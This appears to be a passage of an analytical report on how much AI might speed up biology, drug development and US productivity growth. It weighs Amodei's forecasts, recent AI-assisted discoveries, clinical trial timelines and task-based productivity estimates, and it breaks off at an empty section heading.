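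In October 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after it arrives. He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone on tasks that last hours, days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could control laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to run. Millions of copies would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together.

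Such a system could still be reactive, with a person giving it each task. But it has to do nearly everything a biologist does, including inventing new methods, so the forecast period would not begin with proactive AI that handled only part of that work.

Amodei thinks that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as gene sequencing or CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene editor. He expects AI to make them at least ten times as fast, for three reasons. The same few researchers often make more than one, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries also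 don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once.

These reasons are weaker than they look. Researchers who have made one big discovery also get better equipment and more students, which helps them make the next. Part of the CRISPR delay arose because biologists could not tell what the system was for until others had sequenced enough viruses to compare it with. Amodei's tenfold estimate also depends on his argument that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries. If major discoveries drove only half of all progress and AI made only that half ten times as fast, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast.

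He concedes that cells and animals grow at their own speed, good data are scarce, and some biological systems are too complex to predict. He also concedes that laws and habits change slowly and that nothing can break the laws of physics. He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and many fail the first time.

His list of results includes preventing or treating nearly all infectious disease, doubling the human lifespan to 150 years and cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more. At least one of these, the cancer figure, goes beyond his own forecast. He says cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that rate, 50 years of progress would cut them by 64% and 100 years by 87%. A cut of 95% would take almost 150 years.

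Amodei has since changed the starting date more than the forecast. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and that, on an aggressive timetable, the advances on his list would arrive between 2031 and 2036. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines powerful AI arriving around 2027 but says it could be considerably further off. His 5 to 10 years would end between 2032 and 2037 with a 2027 start, or between 2035 and 2040 with a 2030 start. He has also called for AI companies to slow down, which would delay the start. But in September 2026 he told the UN Security Council to expect "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

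### A hypothesis in two days

The best-known case of AI matching a biologist's idea concerns superbugs, bacteria that resist antibiotics. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how one family of these bacteria spreads resistance. They had not yet published the answer when Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent from Google, in 2024. Co-Scientist runs many copies of a language model that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses.

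Within two days it returned five possible explanations. The first was the team's own hypothesis, that the bacteria's resistance genes travel between species by acquiring viral tails that work like keys. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

Penadés chose the question, and his team had already done the experiments. New Scientist reported in 2025 that Co-Scientist's material also included a 2023 paper in which the same team described these genetic elements taking tails from viruses. The remaining step, inferring that tails from different viruses could explain the jump between species, was useful but much smaller than the whole discovery.

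Google DeepMind says that the idea would have saved the team years. It could have spared them some wrong turns, but they would still have had to prove it. If the project took nine years, with five spent finding the right idea and four testing it, having the idea at the start would have made the project 2.25 times as fast. If finding the idea took only two of the nine years, the project would have been about 1.3 times as fast. Nobody has published how the team's time was actually divided.

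A second case involved a new prediction. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He picked two drugs and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped the cells regenerate. Scientists again chose the question and ran the tests. Five drugs are too few to show that the AI chooses better. If exactly two of the five work, a random split would put both among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

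### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in which Claude had more freedom. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the first results from a laboratory the company set up that spring. Its scientists asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

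*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, examining more than 200,000 enzymes, selecting about 3,500 candidate systems and writing detailed reports on the best 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria, next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature for earlier descriptions and filed a report for people to review. Anthropic says that this kind of analysis takes an expert weeks or months.

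People chose the type of enzyme, and the agents decided which examples deserved attention. The agents' choice is closer to proactive AI than anything Co-Scientist did. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, calls it a real shift from asking AI to analyse a given dataset.

Human scientists then did all the laboratory work. They found that the virus copies the repeats into a series of short RNAs, as bacteria do with CRISPR. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, so the claimed discovery is the repeats and a partner protein. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and other scientists have not reviewed the results.

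Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, partly by analysing the same public data from a 2022 experiment that Claude later used. The group had not published any of this, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper with Claude while using it for his work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirms that he and others had discussed the system with Mestre for years.

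Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them. Mestre says he can't prove that his work reached the model. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more human direction and prior knowledge than the word "autonomous" suggests. Some evidence supports this view. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and did not publish their exact prompts. Four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin.

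On Mestre's evidence, therefore, Claude was not the first to find the system, though it may have found it independently. For a forecast, the dates in his account matter more than who deserves the credit. Mestre found the enzymes in 2022, and four years later neither he nor Anthropic could say what they were for. Bonnie Berger of MIT says in TecnoAndroid's *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR* that scientists often find interesting patterns in DNA, and that the slow part is working out what they do. For CRISPR, that took about 20 years, and the first medicine took nearly 20 more.

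Suppose finding a pattern takes two months and understanding it takes two years. Cutting the two months to a day would make the project only 8% faster. AI would still help if it found hundreds of patterns that people would never have looked for, but biologists would then need a way to decide which to study.

The dispute could also slow research. Mestre is ending his projects with Claude, and Finkelstein expects other scientists to hesitate to give AI tools their unpublished results. Mathematicians had the same worry after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

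### Robots, hands and test tubes

AI speeds up laboratory work most when a machine can run the experiment and the result comes back quickly. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a protein, using the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the data to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of the protein was 40% below the previous best. People chose the goal, prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines. The project used a single, easily measured protein, so it provides little evidence of how well the method works on others.

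Many drugs work by attaching tightly to a target, and a binder is a small protein that does this. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how two models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed binders for 15 targets with little human involvement. Anthropic chose the targets and gave the models a detailed opening prompt. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the binders.

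More than 20% of Claude's protein binder designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15% that Anthropic considers typical for the field. Success rates ranged from 90% on the easiest target to zero on the hardest, and eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports at least one working design for 14 of the 15 targets. At face value, these rates mean that the same number of tests would yield 1.3 to 2 times as many working binders as is typical. But most of the targets came from standard benchmarks that protein designers have studied heavily, so the success rate on new targets could be lower.

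AI can also save a good deal of time in designing protein binders. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that designing a new binder used to take months per target, while making and testing it still takes weeks. If design took three months and testing takes four weeks, removing the design time would make the process about four times as fast. Adaptyv Bio wants AI to send designs to an automated laboratory and learn from the measurements. Each round of design and testing could then take a few weeks, and faster AI would not shorten it further.

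Most laboratories have no such robots, so AI would have to work through people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of this. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks modelled on work with viruses. Half could use AI models and the internet, and half only the internet. The trial found no significant benefit from AI on its main measure, the number of people who completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

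So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, but the uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62 means there may have been no benefit. The models were also more than a year older than those of October 2026, and trained scientists might use advice better than beginners. Still, good written instructions did not replace practice at the bench in this trial.

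Robots may not replace hands-on lab work soon. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London, quoted by Scripps News, says that biology needs robots that can do the fiddly, one-off tasks a good student does almost by instinct, and that current robots aren't close. Some other obstacles are much easier to remove. When Luebbert and her team asked AI agents to collect virus sequences from a public database, even the strongest models were too unreliable, but a dedicated retrieval tool raised their accuracy to nearly 100%.

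### More ideas than anyone can test

Google DeepMind expects testing to become the main bottleneck in most sciences. Agents make hypotheses easy to produce, but researchers still have to test them on real cells or materials, and many already struggle to get time in the facilities they need. Biology has no equivalent of the computer checks that can verify some mathematical proofs. Automated laboratories will help, but they are expensive, suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster.

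Suppose a laboratory can test 20 ideas a year and one in ten turns out to be right, so it makes two discoveries. If AI gives it 200 ideas of the same quality, it still makes two discoveries, because it can still test only 20. If AI also ranked the 200 ideas so well that three in ten of those tested were right, the laboratory would make six discoveries a year without new equipment.

The quality of AI's ideas therefore matters much more than their number. The binder results are encouraging because they measure quality directly. Wrong ideas waste experts' time as well as lab tests, since an expert has to find the mistakes. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the Co-Scientist project, warns that one invented claim on the tenth page of a report can ruin the whole report. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction,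 so researchers can see what to check. Nobody has produced similarly useful scores for open-ended scientific reasoning.

Governments have started to pay for more testing. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of automated laboratories. The largest American effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to connect AI with the Department of Energy's laboratories and supercomputers. The department's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

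Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of 7.2% a year. That is ambitious if "productivity" means what Bloom and colleagues meant by it, because their estimates for the US economy imply that research productivity falls by about 5% a year. Doubling it over the decade would leave it 3.4 times as high as that trend predicts. If "productivity" means papers or experiments per scientist, AI could double it without making society much better off. It is unclear which meaning the goal uses, and the goal also includes "impact", which is even harder to measure.

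The mission is too new to have changed either figure. In his order, Trump asked the department to demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific problem within 270 days, by late August 2026. In July, Google DeepMind still described the link between the national laboratories, universities and AI companies as a future development.

### Where a drug's years go

Medicine also requires clinical trials, which are slower than laboratory tests. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 4 for discovery and 8 for trials and approval. Making discovery ten times faster would shorten the total to 8.4 years, so the whole process would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

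Using real durations gives almost the same answer. In *How to improve R&D productivity*, Paul and colleagues (2010) used data from large drug companies to estimate how long each stage takes and how many projects make it to the next. Phase I trials mainly test safety in a small number of people, Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials test it in large groups.

| Stage | Years | Projects that pass |
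|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 51% |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 70% |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 | 91% |

The total is 13.5 years. If AI made the first stage ten times as fast, a drug would take 9.45 years, again a 1.4-fold gain. If the safety tests before human trials also became ten times as fast, which is unlikely while they use live animals, the gain would be 1.6-fold. These figures may overstate the gain from AI, because trials seem to have become slower. The industry group BIO found that between 2011 and 2020, successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase I to approval, compared with the 8 years in the table.

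Amodei has three replies to this kind of arithmetic. One is that AI could develop many drugs in parallel. Ten times as many candidates could eventually bring ten times as many approvals a year, even if each drug took just as long. But the extra trials would need funding and patients. Discovery and early testing made up about a third of the cost of each new drug in Paul and colleagues' estimates, so making them free would let the same budget support only about 1.5 times as many drugs. The extra drugs would also arrive late. A project that began in 2027 and spent half a year in discovery and nine years in the remaining stages would reach patients in the second half of 2036.

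Higher success rates would help more, because most of the money goes on drugs that fail. According to the table, about 12% of drugs that enter Phase I reach the market. Phase II has the lowest pass rate, and raising it from 34% to 68% would double the number of new drugs from the same number of Phase I trials. Patients would less often have to wait for a second or third attempt after a failure, although no single drug would arrive sooner.

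Amodei's boldest reply is that trials themselves could become much shorter. He argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in about nine months, and he assumes that very good drugs could take about a year. The table applies a tenfold speed-up to everything before human trials and shows how much depends on this assumption.

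| Time for trials and approval | Total time per drug | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years, as now | 8.6 years | 1.6 |
| 4 years | 4.6 years | 3.0 |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 8.7 |

If trials took one year, researchers could make about six attempts in a decade, each learning from the last, but if trials took eight years, they would have time for only one. Amodei's forecast for medicine therefore depends at least as much on the length of trials as on the intelligence of AI.

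COVID vaccines became available unusually quickly because the disease was spreading so fast that enough trial participants caught it within months to show whether the vaccines worked, and because governments paid companies to manufacture doses before approval. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease in healthy people would take years to test, however well it worked. Better drugs would still shorten many trials, especially in advanced cancers, where a strong effect appears quickly. Trials of treatments for ageing could take decades unless researchers found an early sign in the blood or tissues that reliably predicted the outcome. Amodei thinks finding one may be the most important step towards longer lives.

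### How AI-designed drugs are doing

Enough AI-designed drugs have entered trials to allow a first comparison with other drugs. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted those that had finished each phase by the end of 2023. In Phase I, 21 of 24 (88%) succeeded, far above the usual rate. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is close to the usual rate.

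If both rates held and Phase III stayed the same, about 22% of drugs entering trials would reach the market instead of 12%. But ten drugs are far too few to establish the Phase II rate, which could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Results so far suggest that AI is good at designing molecules that are safe and behave predictably in the body. It is less clear that AI is any better at choosing which biological process to target, and a wrong choice is a common reason for failure in Phase II.

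Rentosertib is the most informative case because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. In a 12-week Phase II trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, so the drug still needs a much larger trial. Insilico says it went from choosing a target to choosing a molecule in about 18 months, a third of the usual 4.5 years. If every later stage took the usual time, that would cut total development time from 13.5 years to 10.5.

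Other results are mixed. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug designed with machine learning and physics simulations, had met its main goals in two Phase III trials. An approved drug had already shown that zasocitinib's target was a good one, so AI helped to improve the molecule but did not have to find the target. Recursion, a company that uses AI to search images of cells for possible treatments, dropped its leading drug for a brain disorder in May 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

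Phase II results for AI-designed drugs would change the forecast for medicine more than further announcements of discoveries. If their true pass rate were 50%, about 70 completed programmes would usually be enough to distinguish it from the ordinary rate of 34%. Researchers should count drugs with new targets separately, since those test whether AI can work out the biology of a disease. They should also record how long each drug takes to get from its first human trial to approval. If that time stayed near eight years, even a large rise in the pass rate would bring few extra medicines before 2036.

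## The US economy so far, and estimates from task savings

A new AI model can reach millions of office workers within days, whereas a new medicine takes years to reach patients. If agents had already sped up much of the country's work, US output per hour would be noticeably higher. It has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but AI probably explains little of the change.

### Productivity since 2019

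Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when technology improves, but also when workers get more equipment or better training. Total factor productivity (TFP) excludes the gains from equipment and training.

Labour productivity outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). An annualised rate assumes the quarter's pace continues for a full year, so a single good quarter can look dramatic. Productivity was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, the same as the average since 1947 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

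TFP figures come out once a year. The table gives average annual growth from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| Period | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–07 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–19 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–25 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Both measures have recovered from the weak years after 2007, but neither has returned to its 2000–07 pace. TFP growth nearly halved in 2025, the year coding agents came into wide use. It averaged 1.3% in the three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a rate the economy had also reached before generative AI.

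Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had a small effect on national productivity growth and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. They still expect large and lasting effects later. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly but calls the signs debatable.

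### Why the figures are hard to interpret

Productivity changes with the business cycle. When firms lay off their least experienced workers in a recession, average output per hour rises even though nobody works better. This happened in 2020 and partly reversed in 2021. Weak hiring can also affect productivity. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annualised 3.7% while hours hardly changed. Firms may have found better ways of working, or they may have been getting more out of their existing staff until they felt confident enough to hire.

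Revisions are another difficulty. The Bureau first estimated productivity growth in early 2026 at 0.8%, cut the estimate to 0.3% in June (Quartz, 2026), and raised it back to 0.8% in August. In November it also raised its annual figures for labour productivity growth, to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*.

Building a data centre adds to GDP as soon as the work takes place, long before anyone uses the building to do a job faster. Imported chips and servers don't add to GDP, because it covers only what the country produces. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the effect of higher share prices, which encourage people to spend, brings the total to 0.6%. When demand rises like this,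 firms run their existing staff and equipment harder, which for a while looks like higher productivity.

Once a data centre opens, it counts as capital, so it can raise labour productivity without raising TFP, because its customers' workers have more equipment to work with. Even this effect was hard to see by 2025. Capital input, the Bureau's measure of the services firms get from their equipment, buildings and software, grew by 2.7% that year, about as fast as in the previous four years. The 2025 figure is preliminary and is based on six broad asset types instead of the usual 90.

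The national accounts also have no separate line for AI, so economists have to infer its effects by comparing industries. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) finds in its main model that AI raises productivity, but the result is weaker in an alternative model.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

AI can't have much effect on national output until firms use it for a large part of their work. The Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% did at the end of 2025. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports 22% on the same question by July 2026. If the share kept growing by four points every seven months or so, half of all firms would be using AI by the second half of 2030.

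Other surveys give higher numbers. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, 46% of small firms used AI, as TechRadar's *Small businesses that adopt AI are more optimistic about growth* reports. But only 51% of those, or about 23% of all firms surveyed, had built it even partly into their business processes. Individuals took up AI faster than firms did. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 used it by late 2024, a faster start than personal computers or the internet had.

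None of these figures measures how much work AI does. A firm where one person drafts a weekly email with a chatbot may count the same as one that runs agents all night. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at typical US firms and describe adoption as widespread but shallow. The executives perceived larger productivity gains from AI than were measured.

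The most detailed evidence on agents comes from 66 interviews that Anthropic's economists held at 58 of the company's customers, including law practices, dental groups and a trucking company. They recorded close to 300 uses of AI. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that firms rarely got much from AI when they simply gave staff access and waited, because teams settled for narrow uses of modest value. The sample isn't representative, and Anthropic's customers probably use agents more than most firms do.

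The Census Bureau could ask firms what share of their working hours goes on tasks that agents now do, and match the answers to each firm's output. If productivity rose mainly in firms where that share was high, national productivity would probably rise as the share grew in other firms.

### Adding up savings task by task

Because the national figures can't yet settle the question, economists also build estimates from individual tasks. They multiply two numbers:

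productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI makes tasks that account for 10% of the economy's costs 20% cheaper, the country can produce the same output for 2% less, so TFP rises by about 2%. This rule, called Hulten's theorem, is most accurate for small changes.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, applied the method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to forecast the following ten years:

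1. About 20% of the economy's tasks, weighted by value, are "exposed", meaning that AI could do them or help substantially.
2. Using AI will be profitable for only 23% of those within ten years. This leaves 4.6% of the economy's tasks.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of a task by 27%, the average from experiments with customer support and professional writing.
4. Labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%.
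5. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66%.

That is the gain for the whole decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowers the ten-year estimate to 0.53% because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn, and he expects AI to save less on harder ones. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts Acemoglu's conclusion with that of Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who sees the potential for "massive productivity gains".

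### The same method, ten times the answer

In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use Acemoglu's method with different inputs. They argue that the research supports anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a middle estimate of 0.68. The table compares Acemoglu's inputs with a set of values that gives this middle estimate.

| Input | Acemoglu | Values that give 0.68 points a year | Effect on the result |
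|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | × 3.0 |
| Exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | × 2.2 |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | × 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53% | 57% | × 1.1 |

The first two inputs account for most of the tenfold gap. Together they multiply the result by 6.5, while a larger saving on each task multiplies it by only 1.5. The main disagreement is therefore about how much of the economy's work AI will take on within the decade.

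Later evidence has weakened Acemoglu's 23% more than any of his other inputs. The figure comes from a study of computer vision, software that recognises images. At the time, firms often had to pay to adapt this software to each task. One language model can handle many tasks without that adaptation, and it keeps getting cheaper to run. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year and computing is the main expense, a task that costs ten times too much to automate becomes affordable in about two years.

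His 20% exposure figure also looks low, since it rests on judgements of what language models could do in 2023, before agents could complete tasks that take people hours. But 60% may be too high. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that AI will affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and a job can count as affected when AI helps with only some of its tasks.

The 27% saving comes from experiments with early chatbots, and agents can now save far more time on some tasks. But field studies of coding found that most of the gain disappeared before it reached a finished product. If the saving stays at 27%, exposure doubles to 40% and the profitable share rises to 50%, the result is about 0.3 points a year, between the two estimates.

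The national figures can't rule out any of these estimates. If TFP growth varies randomly by about one percentage point from year to year, its ten-year average would still vary by about 0.3 points. An AI effect of 0.07 points a year would then be too small to detect even in 2036, and an effect of 0.7 points would be only just large enough.

### An estimate from Claude conversations

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on records of people using AI instead of the older experiments. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken with and without AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken a person about an hour and a half, and AI cut the time by about 80%. After weighting the tasks by their importance in the economy, Anthropic concluded that the models of 2025 could add 1.8 points a year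 to labour productivity growth if they spread across the economy within ten years. Multiplying by labour's share of income, about 0.6, gives roughly 1.1 points of TFP growth a year.

The first estimate assumed that every task succeeded. In January 2026 Anthropic allowed for failures, which reduced the estimated gain in labour productivity to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points a year. This is equivalent to a TFP gain of 0.6 to 0.7 points, close to Aghion and Bunel's middle estimate.

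Failures and checking can greatly reduce the time AI saves. Suppose a task takes 90 minutes by hand and 18 minutes with AI, a saving of 80%. If AI fails one time in three and the worker must then do the task by hand, the average time is 18 + 30 = 48 minutes, and the saving falls to 47%. If the worker also spends 10 minutes checking every result, the saving falls to 36%. Anthropic's estimate doesn't include time spent checking after the conversation ends.

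Another weakness is that people probably bring Claude the tasks where it helps most. The estimate also relies on Claude's guesses of how long the work would have taken, which are hard to make without knowing the worker or the company. But it holds AI at its 2025 level for the whole decade, which could easily make it too low.

### Work that nobody was paying for

The task-savings method covers only work that people already do. It leaves out new products, as well as faster research, which could keep raising productivity after the savings on existing tasks run out. It also leaves out useful work that nobody would have requested, which is the gain specific to proactive AI.

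A hypothetical factory has 1,000 machines. Searching one machine's records for early signs of a fault takes $200 of an engineer's time. A search prevents an average of $1,000 in lost output for each of the 50 least reliable machines and $150 for each of the other 950, so the factory checks only the 50. AI then cuts the cost of a search to $20. The task-savings method counts $180 saved on each of the 50 searches, or $9,000 a year.

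A proactive system would check the other 950 machines too. Each search would cost $20 and prevent $150 of losses, for a net gain of $130, or $123,500 in total. That is almost 14 times the saving on the work the factory already did, and the method leaves all of it out because nobody was paying for those searches.

But the extra gain depends on how much time engineers spend confirming each result. If confirming a result took $100 of an engineer's time, the gain would drop to $28,500, and at $130 it would disappear. In other workplaces, the neglected work may be worth very little to begin with.

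Firms already report gains of this kind. The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues attributed their gains mainly to innovation and higher demand, and less to cutting costs. In Anthropic's interviews, most of the successes involved producing more, and only about half of those came from speeding up work the teams already did. The rest came from better products or new services. One dental office, for example, uses an agent to answer late-night calls that used to go to voicemail. If half of the gains across the economy came from outside existing tasks, estimates based on task savings would be too low by a factor of two, but interviews at 58 customers of one AI company aren't enough to establish that share.

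### Electric motors, computers and the J-curve

Even a very useful technology can take decades to raise productivity. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how this happened with electricity. A nineteenth-century factory had one large steam engine, which turned overhead shafts that drove every machine by belts. The first owners to electrify often replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and put up cheaper single-storey buildings. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power in 1900, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

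Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Labour productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after firms had reorganised stock control, ordering and deliveries around computers. The boost was also temporary, since growth in both measures of productivity slowed sharply after 2007.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, offers an explanation for why measured productivity can fall before it rises when firms adopt a new technology. The firms must also redesign their procedures and retrain their staff, and the national accounts mostly don't count these investments as output. Suppose a firm with 100 workers moves 5 of them to redesigning its procedures for two years. It sells about 5% less with the same payroll, so its measured productivity falls. Later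 all 100 use the new procedures and sell 10% more than before, so measured productivity rises. On a graph, the fall and rise look like a letter J.

The curve understates productivity growth during the dip because it leaves out the value of the new procedures, and overstates it during the later rise because it includes returns on an investment that statisticians never recorded. After correcting for unrecorded investments connected with computers and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures.

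The slowdown in TFP in 2025 could be the bottom of a J-curve, but it would also be expected if AI were having little effect. To tell which explanation is right, economists would have to measure how much firms are reorganising, for example by recording the hours staff spend redesigning work around AI. Finding little reorganisation would weaken the case for optimism about AI.

### Can agents speed up their own adoption?

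Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the later steps of building useful products, getting people to use them and changing organisations to suit. They expect these later steps to be slower because people and institutions take time to adapt.

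They think adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the health software company Epic that warned hospital staff, without being asked, when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospital use it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Proactive AI will face the same problem in other fields, because testing on past records can't show how often it will interrupt people unnecessarily.

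Regulation slows some industries further. The Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen's Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* reports that even Andreessen, a venture capitalist and prominent AI enthusiast, expects AI's economic impact to disappoint utopians. He says government policy keeps health care, education and housing from adopting new technology quickly. If slow industries made up 40% of the economy and adopted no AI, an estimate of 0.7 points a year would fall to about 0.4.

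But unlike electric motors, AI agents can do some of the work needed to adopt them. They can connect old programs, write instructions for staff and build tools for tasks that no software company would bother with. This is already happening on a small scale. Anthropic's interviewees described 100 internal tools they had built with AI, of which 80 automated work that people had done by hand and 20 replaced software that the firms used to buy.

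Agents have so far helped less with persuading people. In the same interviews, the most valuable uses almost always required changes to procedures, roles or reporting lines. One firm tried to double its expert reviewers' output with an automated approval process. The reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards to cooperate.

Suppose reorganising a firm around AI takes ten years, four for technical work and six for negotiation, training and building trust. If agents made the technical work ten times as fast, the whole change would take 6.4 years. A firm that started in 2027 would finish in 2033 instead of 2037, and the gains would arrive within the decade. The forecast for 2036 therefore depends a good deal on how much of the delay is technical.

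## Forecasts that start from abundant research effort

Estimates based on task savings leave out faster research, which could be AI's largest effect on growth. Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Acemoglu's is near the bottom. Forecasters get much higher figures if they assume that progress depends on research effort and that AI can multiply that effort.

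### A century of progress in ten years

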